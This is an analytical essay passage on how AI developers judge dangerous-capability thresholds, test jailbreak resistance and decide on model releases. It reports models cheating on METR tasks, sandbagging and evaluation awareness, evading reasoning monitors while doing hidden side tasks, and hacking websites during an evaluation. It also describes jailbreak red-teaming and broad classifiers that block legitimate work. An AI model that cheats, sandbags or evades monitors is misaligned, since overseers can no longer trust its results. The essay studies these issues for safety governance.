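| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, like the previous model |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | As good as experts on at least 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
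| Designing DNA that assembles correctly and evades screening | Both together, for at least one pathogen | Never both together |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

These results could support either verdict, so "unable to rule out" describes them well. One score was in the range that rules the capability in, but several others did not reach their triggers. Anthropic considered the image questions saturated and the grading of the weapons questions unreliable. Deloitte's specialists found substantially higher risk in parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

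Anthropic's verdict that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold had weaker support. The model's scores on the two virology tasks, 55% and 63.5%, were both in the range where Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation. The uplift trial had also used an earlier version that was probably less capable. Anthropic planned more testing but didn't expect it to change the verdict. Sonnet 4 did clearly worse than Opus 4, but Opus 4 was near the threshold, so this doesn't prove that Sonnet 4 was safely below it.

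Readers can easily mistake a precautionary decision for a finding that a model has reached a threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was "categorizing" Opus 4 under ASL-3, then explained that the company hadn't ruled out that the model belonged at the lower level.

### OpenAI's ratings, from precaution to a finding

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High capability for biological and chemical weapons. It did the same with GPT-5 the next month. In a 2025 system card quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to be cautious.

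It is unclear what would have counted as definitive evidence. Even the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran that summer did not establish whether AI helped novices. A company that waited for proof would have released several more models before getting it.

Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December 2025 that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High cybersecurity risk. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution. To be sure whether the model had reached that threshold, OpenAI would have needed to know how it performed against defended targets in the real world.

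GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a verdict that changed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had Critical cyber capability. On 1 September, it said Astra had reached that level. A Critical verdict is much more restrictive than a High one, because OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. A developer that cared only about speed would have had good reason to keep looking for evidence that Astra was below the threshold.

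The later verdict is still open to doubt, because the Critical level requires success against "hardened" systems and the outside evidence on that was mixed. Astra solved AISI's best-defended range but failed against the targets that Irregular considered fully hardened. Treating the model as Critical was sensible, but the evidence was less conclusive than the change of wording suggests.

In November 2026, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. A High rating also implies that a model is below Critical, which is harder to assess. According to Mowshowitz, scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly from the previous model, while scores on the Critical-level tests rose slightly overall. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't confident about this.

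### Claude Opus 5.5: different evidence for each threshold

Anthropic used different reasoning for each of its two weapons thresholds when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. For CB-1, help with known weapons, Anthropic (2026) found the model about as capable as earlier ones that it had "conservatively treated" as having the capability, so it treated this one the same way. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, from the same month, Anthropic said it was still difficult to be fully confident that any model passes the threshold, 16 months after it had failed to rule the capability out for Opus 4.

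Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was below the CB-2 threshold, which covers help with novel weapons. The model performed about as well as Mythos 5.1, and experts who tried to get dangerous help from it found the same important weaknesses. It struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on the abstracts of papers, and made errors that users without expertise in the area didn't notice.

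These observations are more useful than a low total score because readers can judge whether each weakness would stop an attacker. The lack of new ideas matters most, since CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace scarce experts, and an expert who contributed no ideas would be of limited use to a team developing a novel weapon. The reliance on abstracts seems less reassuring, because a team with recent PhDs could read the papers itself and a developer might fix the problem with better tools. Anthropic also gave Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards than CB-1 alone required of some of its other models, which was a reasonable hedge against being wrong about CB-2.

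Anthropic judges many of its models largely by comparing them with other models. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was below the CB-2 threshold because it was less capable on most tests than Claude Opus 5.5, which was also below the threshold. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three, Anthropic ran only automated biology tests, without human experts or participants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also begins by comparing the model's overall capability with Claude Fable 5's.

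This saves a lot of work, and a model that is worse at everything than a safe one is presumably safe. But a model that is worse on most tests can still be better on some. Haiku 5.5 was better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it couldn't make much use of those predictions in designing new ones. The verdicts also depend on one another, so a mistake about the reference model would affect every model Anthropic had compared with it. Small differences can add up as well. In 2025, Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling" effect in one of its biology tests, where gradual changes could hide the crossing of a threshold.

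### Automated AI research

To judge whether a model has reached a threshold for automated research, a developer can study its own staff at work as well as run tests. The companies have found it hard to turn these observations into a measurement, even though having them should make the threshold easier to judge.

Early determinations relied mostly on tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card lists four for AI research, including one based on code changes by the company's own engineers and one that asks the model to replicate research papers. Tests were enough when models were far from the threshold. In a report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) could simply state that the model did not cross the company's threshold for AI research. By November 2025, the decision to keep Claude Opus 4.5 at its existing safety level was "non-trivial", according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.5*. After the next release,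 Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and wasn't on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

As the tests became less informative, Anthropic also asked its staff about their experience with the models. Staff know which parts of their work a model can do, but they may misjudge how much faster it makes them, as the developers in METR's trial did. METR considered Anthropic's survey weak evidence about risk, although it agreed with the company's conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low.

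Even an accurate productivity estimate doesn't directly measure progress. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and a model makes them twice as fast at it. The coding then takes 20% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, so the whole job takes 80% as long and they work 1.25 times as fast. If the model did all the coding instantly, they would work only about 1.67 times as fast. Progress would probably speed up by less than that, because it also depends on computing power for experiments.

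Anthropic therefore also asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. This is closer to what the company worries about, but it takes months to observe, and the company has to separate the effect of AI from that of more chips and staff. Anthropic reported no such doubling for Opus 5.5. It also tested the model on real engineering problems that its staff had solved. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, below the 85% that Anthropic expects from a model that could replace its research staff.

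Other models' scores help to interpret this one. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on what appears to be the same test, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are broadly similar in ability, so a gap of four or five points probably means little. The gap between 62.8% and 85% is much bigger, but 85% is Anthropic's guess, and nobody can check it until a model scores that high. A model could also double the pace of research without being able to replace every researcher.

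EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI determined in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol did not. OpenAI's High level, equivalent to giving each researcher a good engineering assistant, is much lower than Anthropic's threshold, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's verdict on Opus 5.5. OpenAI described Astra as the first model at this level that it was deploying "externally", so an internal model may have reached it earlier.

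### One model, three time horizons

Whether a model is judged to have reached a threshold can depend heavily on how its results are scored. In METR's 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated, getting credit for a task without doing it in the intended way. METR calculated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating.

A small invented example shows why the choice matters so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two:

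| How the tester counts cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failure | 3 of 10, or 30% |
| Left out | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| As success | 8 of 10, or 80% |

The model's success rate on these tasks is below 50% under the strictest rule, so its time horizon is shorter than the tasks. Under the other two rules the rate is above 50%, so the horizon is longer than the tasks. If the model cheats mostly on the longest tasks, the choice of rule can change the estimate greatly, because there are few other results from which to estimate the model's real limit.

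The best rule depends on the question. A company that wants to know whether a model can do a researcher's job should probably count cheating as failure, since it would get no useful work from those attempts. But this may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. For someone worried about AI systems evading human control, the ability to find a flaw in the scoring system is a bad sign. A developer that wants to rule out a danger should look at the highest plausible figure and choose the rule before it knows which one gives the result it prefers.

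The choice matters more because METR had earlier judged even a 20-hour horizon too short to reach either of its levels of concern. Only the lowest of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol is under 20 hours. If either of the other two is used, METR's earlier judgment is no longer a reason to think the model isn't dangerous. Neither figure shows that the model is dangerous, though, because METR never said that danger begins at 20 hours. METR did not consider the figures robust.

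The levels of concern also seem to lie above the range that METR's tasks can measure. METR said in May 2026 that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours. If a 15-hour result is reassuring and the danger begins beyond 20 hours, the tasks can show that a weaker model is safe, but they can only show that a stronger one is past the measurable range. METR then can't rule out danger from the stronger model unless it builds longer tasks or has other evidence, such as how the model performs when companies use it for real research. Longer tasks are expensive to build, partly because someone has to find out how long skilled people take to complete them.

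### Models that can recognise a test

Low scores are also less trustworthy if a model can tell a test from real use, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. Such a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*, either because training had taught it to avoid showing dangerous skills or because it was pursuing a goal that restrictions would obstruct. OpenAI counts both the ability to perform differently in tests and the tendency to do so as part of this danger.

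Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, casts much more doubt on a finding that the model is below a threshold than on a finding that it is above. A working exploit shows that the model can produce one, whereas a failure may be deliberate. Extra runs don't help if the model holds back whenever it recognises a test, because 299 failures are then no more informative than one.

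According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He worries about sandbagging in the biology results, mainly because he worries about it in general rather than because a particular score looks wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

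Reading a model's reasoning is still one of the best ways to find out whether it is deliberately underperforming. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5.5 could carry out a hidden, harmful side task while doing an assigned job. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning almost always caught it. When the reasoning was hidden, the model succeeded 49% of the time on one test. The experiment measured covert action rather than deliberate underperformance, but it shows how much the checks depend on models continuing to reason in a way that people and monitors can follow.

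Developers can also look for sandbagging by training a model briefly on a few correct answers. If its score rises more than so little training could explain, it probably had the skill already. Developers can also compare dangerous tasks with harmless ones that need the same skills. A model that designs difficult harmless experiments but fails at easier dangerous ones may be sandbagging. If doubts remain, OpenAI's framework says to use a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

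A company can also overestimate its ability to notice bad behaviour, and so put too much weight on not having seen any. One of Anthropic's arguments for low alignment risk is that its monitoring would probably have caught a seriously misbehaving model. Mowshowitz objects that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one of the company's evaluations, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a later review, which it began because of events at OpenAI.

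### What precaution costs

Precautionary determinations make sense when the evidence is this uncertain. The company doesn't have to claim that a dangerous capability is absent when it doesn't know, and it doesn't have to wait for proof that might come only after an attack. It also gets practice with the safeguards. Anthropic said that applying ASL-3 early to Opus 4 let it develop, test and refine them before it needed them.

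But a threshold becomes less informative if, as a precaution, developers treat nearly every model as past it. Anthropic reached much the same verdict on known weapons for Opus 4, the far more capable Opus 5.5, and Haiku 5.5, its small model for routine work. Readers can infer from the verdict which safeguards to expect, but not whether any of these models could really help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic also has less reason to find out through an expensive trial with human participants if it is going to apply the same safeguards regardless of the result. Yet such a trial could show that the safeguards were unnecessary or that the danger was greater than anyone had assumed. In 2025, Anthropic said that it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but that promise means little if nobody determines whether it is.

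Companies also find it easiest to take precautions that barely disrupt their plans. A company that already has safeguards for known weapons loses little by applying them to one more model, but calling a model Critical, or saying that it can replace the company's researchers, could delay products or stop development. Companies are therefore most tempted to find that a model is below the threshold where a mistake would be most serious. OpenAI accepted a Critical rating for Astra, which is some evidence that companies can resist this temptation. Mowshowitz no longer takes the thresholds literally. He expects companies to find a way round a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, and to act on an obvious danger even if the model hasn't technically crossed one. He thinks their recent decisions have mostly been good, but still wants them to honour the thresholds as written.

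Companies could make these verdicts more informative by giving their estimate of the chance that the model has the capability. In the invented weapons example, there were 20 expected deaths a year without the model, and the developer was allowed to add at most 10. Suppose the developer thinks its model either gives attackers no help or makes them 2.5 times as likely to succeed, which would add 30 expected deaths a year. It can release the model without further safeguards only if the chance that the model helps is no more than one in three. A verdict of "can't rule out" could mean a chance of 5%, which would add 1.5 expected deaths and stay within the limit, or 60%, which would add 18 and exceed it.

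## Choosing safeguards and testing whether they suffice

Once a company treats a model as past a threshold, it has to decide what it must do before release. OpenAI does this in two stages, starting by looking up the class of protection that the threshold requires. A model rated High in biology needs safeguards against misuse before release and stronger security for its weights. A High rating in cybersecurity requires both of these, plus safeguards against harmful actions by the model before staff use it on a large scale. A High rating in AI self-improvement requires only the stronger security.

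A team then lists the plausible ways this release could lead to severe harm and chooses safeguards for each. It also has to choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what result is good enough. For instance, if the danger is that novices will get months of laboratory advice, the team might choose a classifier and require it to block 99% of a set of dangerous requests.

The team puts all this in a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a narrower release.

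### Fixed packages and stated outcomes

Anthropic's earlier policy assigned protections to each AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 had one standard for deployment and another for security. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists seven criteria for the deployment standard: threat modelling, several layers of defence, red-teaming, rapid repair, monitoring, rules for trusted users, and equivalent protection on other companies' systems.

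Staff can start building a fixed package of safeguards before the model exists. It is also harder for a company to drop part of the package quietly. In May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer covered any sophisticated insiders, and anyone could see the change by comparing the two versions. But a company can complete every item on the list and still leave the model dangerous, or spend money on measures that a particular release doesn't need.

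OpenAI's framework instead specifies an outcome. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This suits different kinds of release better, since a model with 20 vetted users needs different protection from one that anybody can use. It also lets the company adopt a new kind of safeguard without rewriting its policy. But OpenAI doesn't quantify "sufficiently", and it chooses both the tests and the pass marks for models it wants to release.

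Anthropic's package also specified an outcome, so the two designs were closer in practice than they look. The company had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that this requirement can reasonably be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic took it to mean finding the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It rejected stricter readings that would have required it to guard against every path or stop every attempt. The criterion for red-teaming didn't specify a number of hours or a pass mark either.

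An outsider couldn't have worked out from the policy whether a given set of safeguards would pass. Whether a company fixes the pass marks before it sees the results probably matters more than which design it uses.

### What each safeguard does

Companies combine several safeguards because each one fails in a different way.

| Safeguard | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | Some users find ways to persuade it |
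| Input and output classifiers | Read requests and answers, and block dangerous ones immediately | Have to be fast and cheap, and block some legitimate work |
| Monitoring | Looks for misuse afterwards, often across many conversations | The user may already have the answer |
| Account checks and bans | Limit how often one person can try | Do little if it is easy to open another account |
| Staged or vetted access | Gives the riskiest capabilities only to known users | Someone could deceive the people doing the vetting, or steal a trusted user's credentials |
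| Security of model weights | Stops thieves from running the model without the other safeguards | Hard to maintain against states and insiders |

A company that uses classifiers also has to decide how much legitimate work to block. In July 2026, Anthropic described how it made this choice in cybersecurity for Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as those for ransomware, and to allow ordinary work such as debugging. Anthropic also blocks risky professional work, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), until it has better ways to confirm who is asking. It would mostly like to allow lower-risk tasks, but it still blocks many of them as a buffer, which makes it less likely that a dangerous request will get through. This buffer is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so defenders lost more legitimate uses.

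### How much protection the invented model needs

In the invented weapons example, the largest tolerable uplift was 1.5 times, which corresponds to 10 added expected deaths a year. Suppose the unprotected model makes a group five times as likely to succeed, and that a group the safeguards stop gets no help at all. The average uplift is then a simple function of the share of attackers who get through:

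average uplift = 1 + 4 × share who get through

| Case | Share who get through | Average uplift | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | 10% | 1.4 times | 8 |
| Weaker safeguards | 20% | 1.8 times | 16 |
| Ten tries each, with a 10% chance per try | 65% | 3.6 times | 52 |
| No safeguards | 100% | 5 times | 80 |

Only the first case passes. The model can be released if no more than 12.5% of attackers get through.

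The first and third cases could involve the same safeguards. If each try has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about 65% of attackers get through. To stay within the limit when everyone has ten tries, the company would have to reduce the chance per try to about 1.3%. The company therefore can't tell whether safeguards that "block 90% of attacks" suffice unless it also knows how many times an attacker can try.

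Bans are useful because they reduce the number of tries an attacker gets. If the company bans every attacker after one failure, only 10% get through and the model passes. The company can miss some failures and the model will still pass, but it has to catch nearly four in five. Bans apply to accounts, though, so an attacker who can open a second account gets two tries and a 19% chance of success. That raises the average uplift to about 1.8 times, which is over the limit. A company that relies on bans therefore also needs a way to recognise people who come back.

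Attackers are so rare that banning every flagged account would mostly punish innocent people. If the service has a million users and its detection system wrongly flags 0.1% of them, that is 1,000 innocent people, compared with at most the 20 groups in the example. Banning them all would be hard to defend, so it makes sense to respond in stages, for instance by restricting what a flagged account can do while somebody reviews it.

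Monitoring can also help after attackers have got past the other safeguards, as long as they need many conversations rather than a single answer. If 65% of attackers get through at first, the company can still meet the limit by finding and stopping about 81% of that group before they have learned enough.

The tries probably aren't independent, so the risk could be lower or higher than if they were. Someone with little skill may fail ten times for the same reason. But attackers learn from failure, and if one of them publishes a method that works, nearly everyone can get through until the company fixes the weakness. Anthropic designed its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 largely around the possibility of such a published method.

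### The ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic assumed that a novice trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worried most about *universal jailbreaks*, which work on most questions in a subject, especially those that anyone could find online. At the time, such jailbreaks were easy to obtain for most AI models.

The main new defence was a pair of language-model classifiers that scanned users' messages and Claude's answers. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless uses. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the capability threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic could add slower but more accurate monitoring to find jailbreaks they had missed. It also paid outside firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets, and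 manually vetted organisations that needed exemptions for legitimate research.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls to protect the weights. Staff needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to access the weights. Another control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. If the weights took up a terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second (both figures are invented), copying them would take more than 11 days, during which somebody might notice. Anthropic called this control preliminary. The standard did not cover attacks by states that specifically targeted the company.

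Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. Companies rarely published figures like this, which are useful because later experience can prove them wrong. But the figure is based on judgement, and how much protection it implies depends on how attackers behave. An attacker who needed fresh help on 30 separate days would have to wait 150 to 300 days to get it, while one who could save up questions and ask them all on a day when a jailbreak was available would hardly be delayed.

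Anthropic said it wasn't confident about whether novices could get a large benefit in a short time, and that its protection was weaker if they could. It provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis because it thought that anyone with months to spend on a project would benefit much more from ongoing advice.

The most relevant evidence came from a small trial of the safeguards. Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a model with safeguards and a working jailbreak that an expert had developed. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only internet search, although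 it had an extra day because of technical problems.

This suggests that getting past the safeguards can make a model less useful, so the hypothetical calculation may be too pessimistic in assuming the full fivefold uplift for everyone who gets through. If a jailbroken model gave only a twofold uplift, half of all attackers could get through before the average reached 1.5. But with eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would weaken the model as much.

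### Bounties, red-team hours and outside tests

The simplest way to test a safeguard is to send it many known attacks and count how many it blocks. Anthropic's classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 examples, which were variations on 25 harmful biology questions. If each attempt independently had a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries and a 26% chance in a hundred. Testing with a fixed set of known attacks also doesn't measure how well the classifiers would block attacks from someone who adapts to them.

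Companies therefore also pay people to attack their safeguards. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked participants to get a model protected by an earlier version of the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight. Those four took an average of 50 hours each, and none took less than an estimated 33.

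These figures are encouraging, since 4 in 339 is far below the 12.5% that the invented example allows. All four also received feedback on their answers, which would have made success easier. But one success could help thousands of people if its discoverer published it. Anthropic also noted that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and had a lower target for false alarms, so they might have been less robust.

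The challenge is also a good reason not to rely too much on hours of testing. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that got nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would give. If the discovery rate were constant, that result would still be compatible with an average of one discovery every 1,000 hours. The rate also depends heavily on who is searching, and the later public challenge reached people the earlier study had not.

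A bug bounty, or standing reward for reporting weaknesses, encourages people to keep looking for them after release. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. If finding one takes 50 hours, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. The reward has to compete with the black-market price of a jailbreak, so Anthropic said it would watch for sales and might raise its payments. If nobody claims a bounty, the safeguards may be strong, or the reward may be too small to attract skilled people.

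The company then has to fix the weaknesses people report. Anthropic tested this by training a classifier on the earlier half of its red-team data, plus artificial variations, and trying it on the later half. The success rate of attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. However, the false alarm rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Repeated fixes of this kind could gradually make the model useless to biologists unless the company also retrains its classifiers on harmless examples.

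Outside testers can compare companies' safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests that estimated, under identical conditions, how much an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. Cost is a good measure for a release decision because a company can compare it with the budget of the attacker in its threat model. A safeguard that costs $100,000 to defeat might stop a lone novice but not an organised criminal group.

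AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that research by one of its authors, using simple public methods, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. OpenAI's framework provides for outside tests of safeguards only if the company thinks a release warrants them and good testers are available.

### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

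OpenAI relied much more on limiting access for GPT-6 Astra, which it had judged Critical in cybersecurity. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the widely released version can review code for security flaws and patch them, but refuses more advanced requests, such as creating a proof-of-concept exploit (a program showing that a flaw can be used in an attack). At first, only a small group of "alpha testers" got the full cyber capabilities (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI planned to extend advanced access to more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

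OpenAI also staged the general release. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September 2026, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days. In a few days a company may notice obvious faults, but it has little time to learn how determined attackers will behave.

Developers have good reason to restrict access more tightly in cybersecurity than in biology. OpenAI thinks a novice in biology would need repeated, tailored help, so it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow attackers down and worries less about a single answer that gets past one safeguard. In cybersecurity, a single working exploit for widely used software could do serious damage, and monitoring might detect it too late. Keeping the capability away from most users reduces this danger even if monitoring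 is slow.

Restricting access doesn't help if ordinary users can get the same capability through a jailbreak, so OpenAI also strengthened the model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try is independent, an 8.5% failure rate would still let about six in ten attackers through within ten tries. OpenAI therefore also needed classifiers and account restrictions. The tests measured only the model's own refusals, so the six-in-ten estimate is too pessimistic for the released product, which also has these protections.

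OpenAI has another test that accounts for repeated attempts. Automated attackers adapt their approach during a conversation, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a stated number of attempts. Astra did better on this test than earlier models. These results are more useful for a release decision than an average refusal rate, because the company can match the number of attempts to how many it expects an attacker to make before being banned.

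OpenAI applied stricter limits to accounts it assessed as higher-risk. For these accounts, the model refuses a wider range of cyber requests, and monitoring covers activity across conversations, which is meant to catch people who split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. Restricting flagged accounts is less drastic than banning them all, so mistakes do less harm.

Other safeguards addressed what Astra might do without being asked. OpenAI added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user can review the action and continue, but for software developers who connect to the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers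 told it to.

OpenAI concluded that all this sufficiently minimised the risk. Its announcement says the safeguards must, for example, "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing certain exploits, but gives no figure for how often they may fail. The public therefore can't compare Astra's residual risk with a limit, as the invented example does. OpenAI says that its internal report contains more detail, some of which could help attackers. That justifies withholding the details of weaknesses, but probably doesn't justify withholding the maximum acceptable failure rate.

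The limits also burdened legitimate users. OpenAI warned that its safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. It promised to reduce these interruptions over time. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a commercial reason to widen access as well. Because OpenAI both vets the customers and earns money from them, it would be better if someone else checked the vetting.

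### A common rating for jailbreaks

When someone finds a jailbreak, the company has to decide how serious it is. The lack of a common scale became a practical problem in 2026, when export controls led to a brief suspension of Claude Fable 5. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that when Anthropic redeployed the model, it proposed a rating modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry uses to grade security flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, is similar.

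Two of the draft's four scores concern severity (capability gain and scope) and two concern likelihood (ease of deployment and of discovery). Tom's Hardware describes what the lowest and highest scores mean:

| Score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
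| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can carry out an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain counts most in the combined rating and limits how much the other three scores can change it. A jailbreak that is well known and easy to use therefore can't get a high rating if it gives attackers no new capabilities.

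The four scores correspond roughly to the quantities in the invented calculation. Capability gain resembles the uplift an attacker gets once past the safeguards, and the two likelihood scores affect how many attackers get past them. A jailbreak that restored the full fivefold uplift, but that only 5% of attackers could find and use, would raise the average uplift to 1.2 times. If the jailbreak were public and easy to use, the average would approach five times.

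A company could use such a rating to make its release rule more precise. It could promise not to release a model while it knows of an unfixed jailbreak rated critical, and to fix any jailbreak rated high within a week or restrict the model until it does. Outsiders could check this promise much more easily than a promise of "robust" safeguards, provided the company had to disclose the ratings or let someone else assign them.

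But the rating shouldn't decide a release by itself. It grades jailbreaks that people have found, so a company that hardly looked for any would have no bad ratings. It also measures capability gain against a baseline that moves. If several companies' models already gave attackers the same help, a jailbreak could score zero even though it restored everything that had put the model past a threshold. Business Standard says the draft is meant to help organisations decide which weaknesses to fix first, and it seems better suited to that.

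### Models with openly released weights

Most of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy without the classifiers, monitoring or account checks. The developer can't ban a user, fix a weakness in copies people already have, or take the model back. Refusal training remains in the weights, but users can remove it by fine-tuning.

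In the invented example, publishing the weights would give every attacker the full fivefold uplift and add 80 expected deaths a year, eight times the limit, and better classifiers would not change that. The developer could publish the weights only if the model's uplift without safeguards was 1.5 times or less, or if the developer could remove the dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that fine-tuning wouldn't restore it.

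Both standards compared here made it very hard to publish the weights of a model past a threshold, though neither banned it outright. A footnote to Anthropic's ASL-3 standard says it "may be difficult or impossible" for an open-weights model to pass the red-teaming requirement, because fine-tuning could remove its safeguards. The same applies if a company keeps the weights but lets untrusted users fine-tune the model without checks. The ASL-3 security standard also required protection against theft of the weights, which would be pointless if anyone could download them.

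OpenAI treats the release of weights as a significant change in how people can use a model, so an earlier safeguards assessment may no longer apply. Its framework also calls for testers to fine-tune a model before its weights are released to find out what attackers could do with it. Judging the model's capabilities correctly matters much more when the weights will be released. If the company mistakenly finds that a model on its own servers is below the threshold, good safeguards can partly make up for the error and the company can add more later, but it can't rely on either once the weights are public.

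## Making the release decision and recording the reasons

Once a company has evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards, someone has to decide whether that evidence is good enough to release the model. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group receives the Safeguards Report and a Capabilities Report, which gives the automated test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The group, a panel of leaders from across the company, recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

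### Who can object at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has influence but little independence. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. A member who regularly opposed launches would therefore need the leaders she had opposed to reappoint her. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group can't delay a launch by withholding its opinion.

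The board of directors has more power. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But the framework doesn't require the committee to approve a launch in advance. If the board reverses a decision after a release, it can withdraw the model, but users will still have the answers they already received.

OpenAI also keeps an internal record of the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations of the framework. They could therefore find out if leadership overruled the group. The public might not, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release but not whether the group agreed with the decision.

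One advantage of giving one executive the final decision is that everyone knows who is responsible. A company could keep that advantage and still make it harder for the executive to overrule the advisers, for example by requiring the executive to explain the decision to the board before the launch.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

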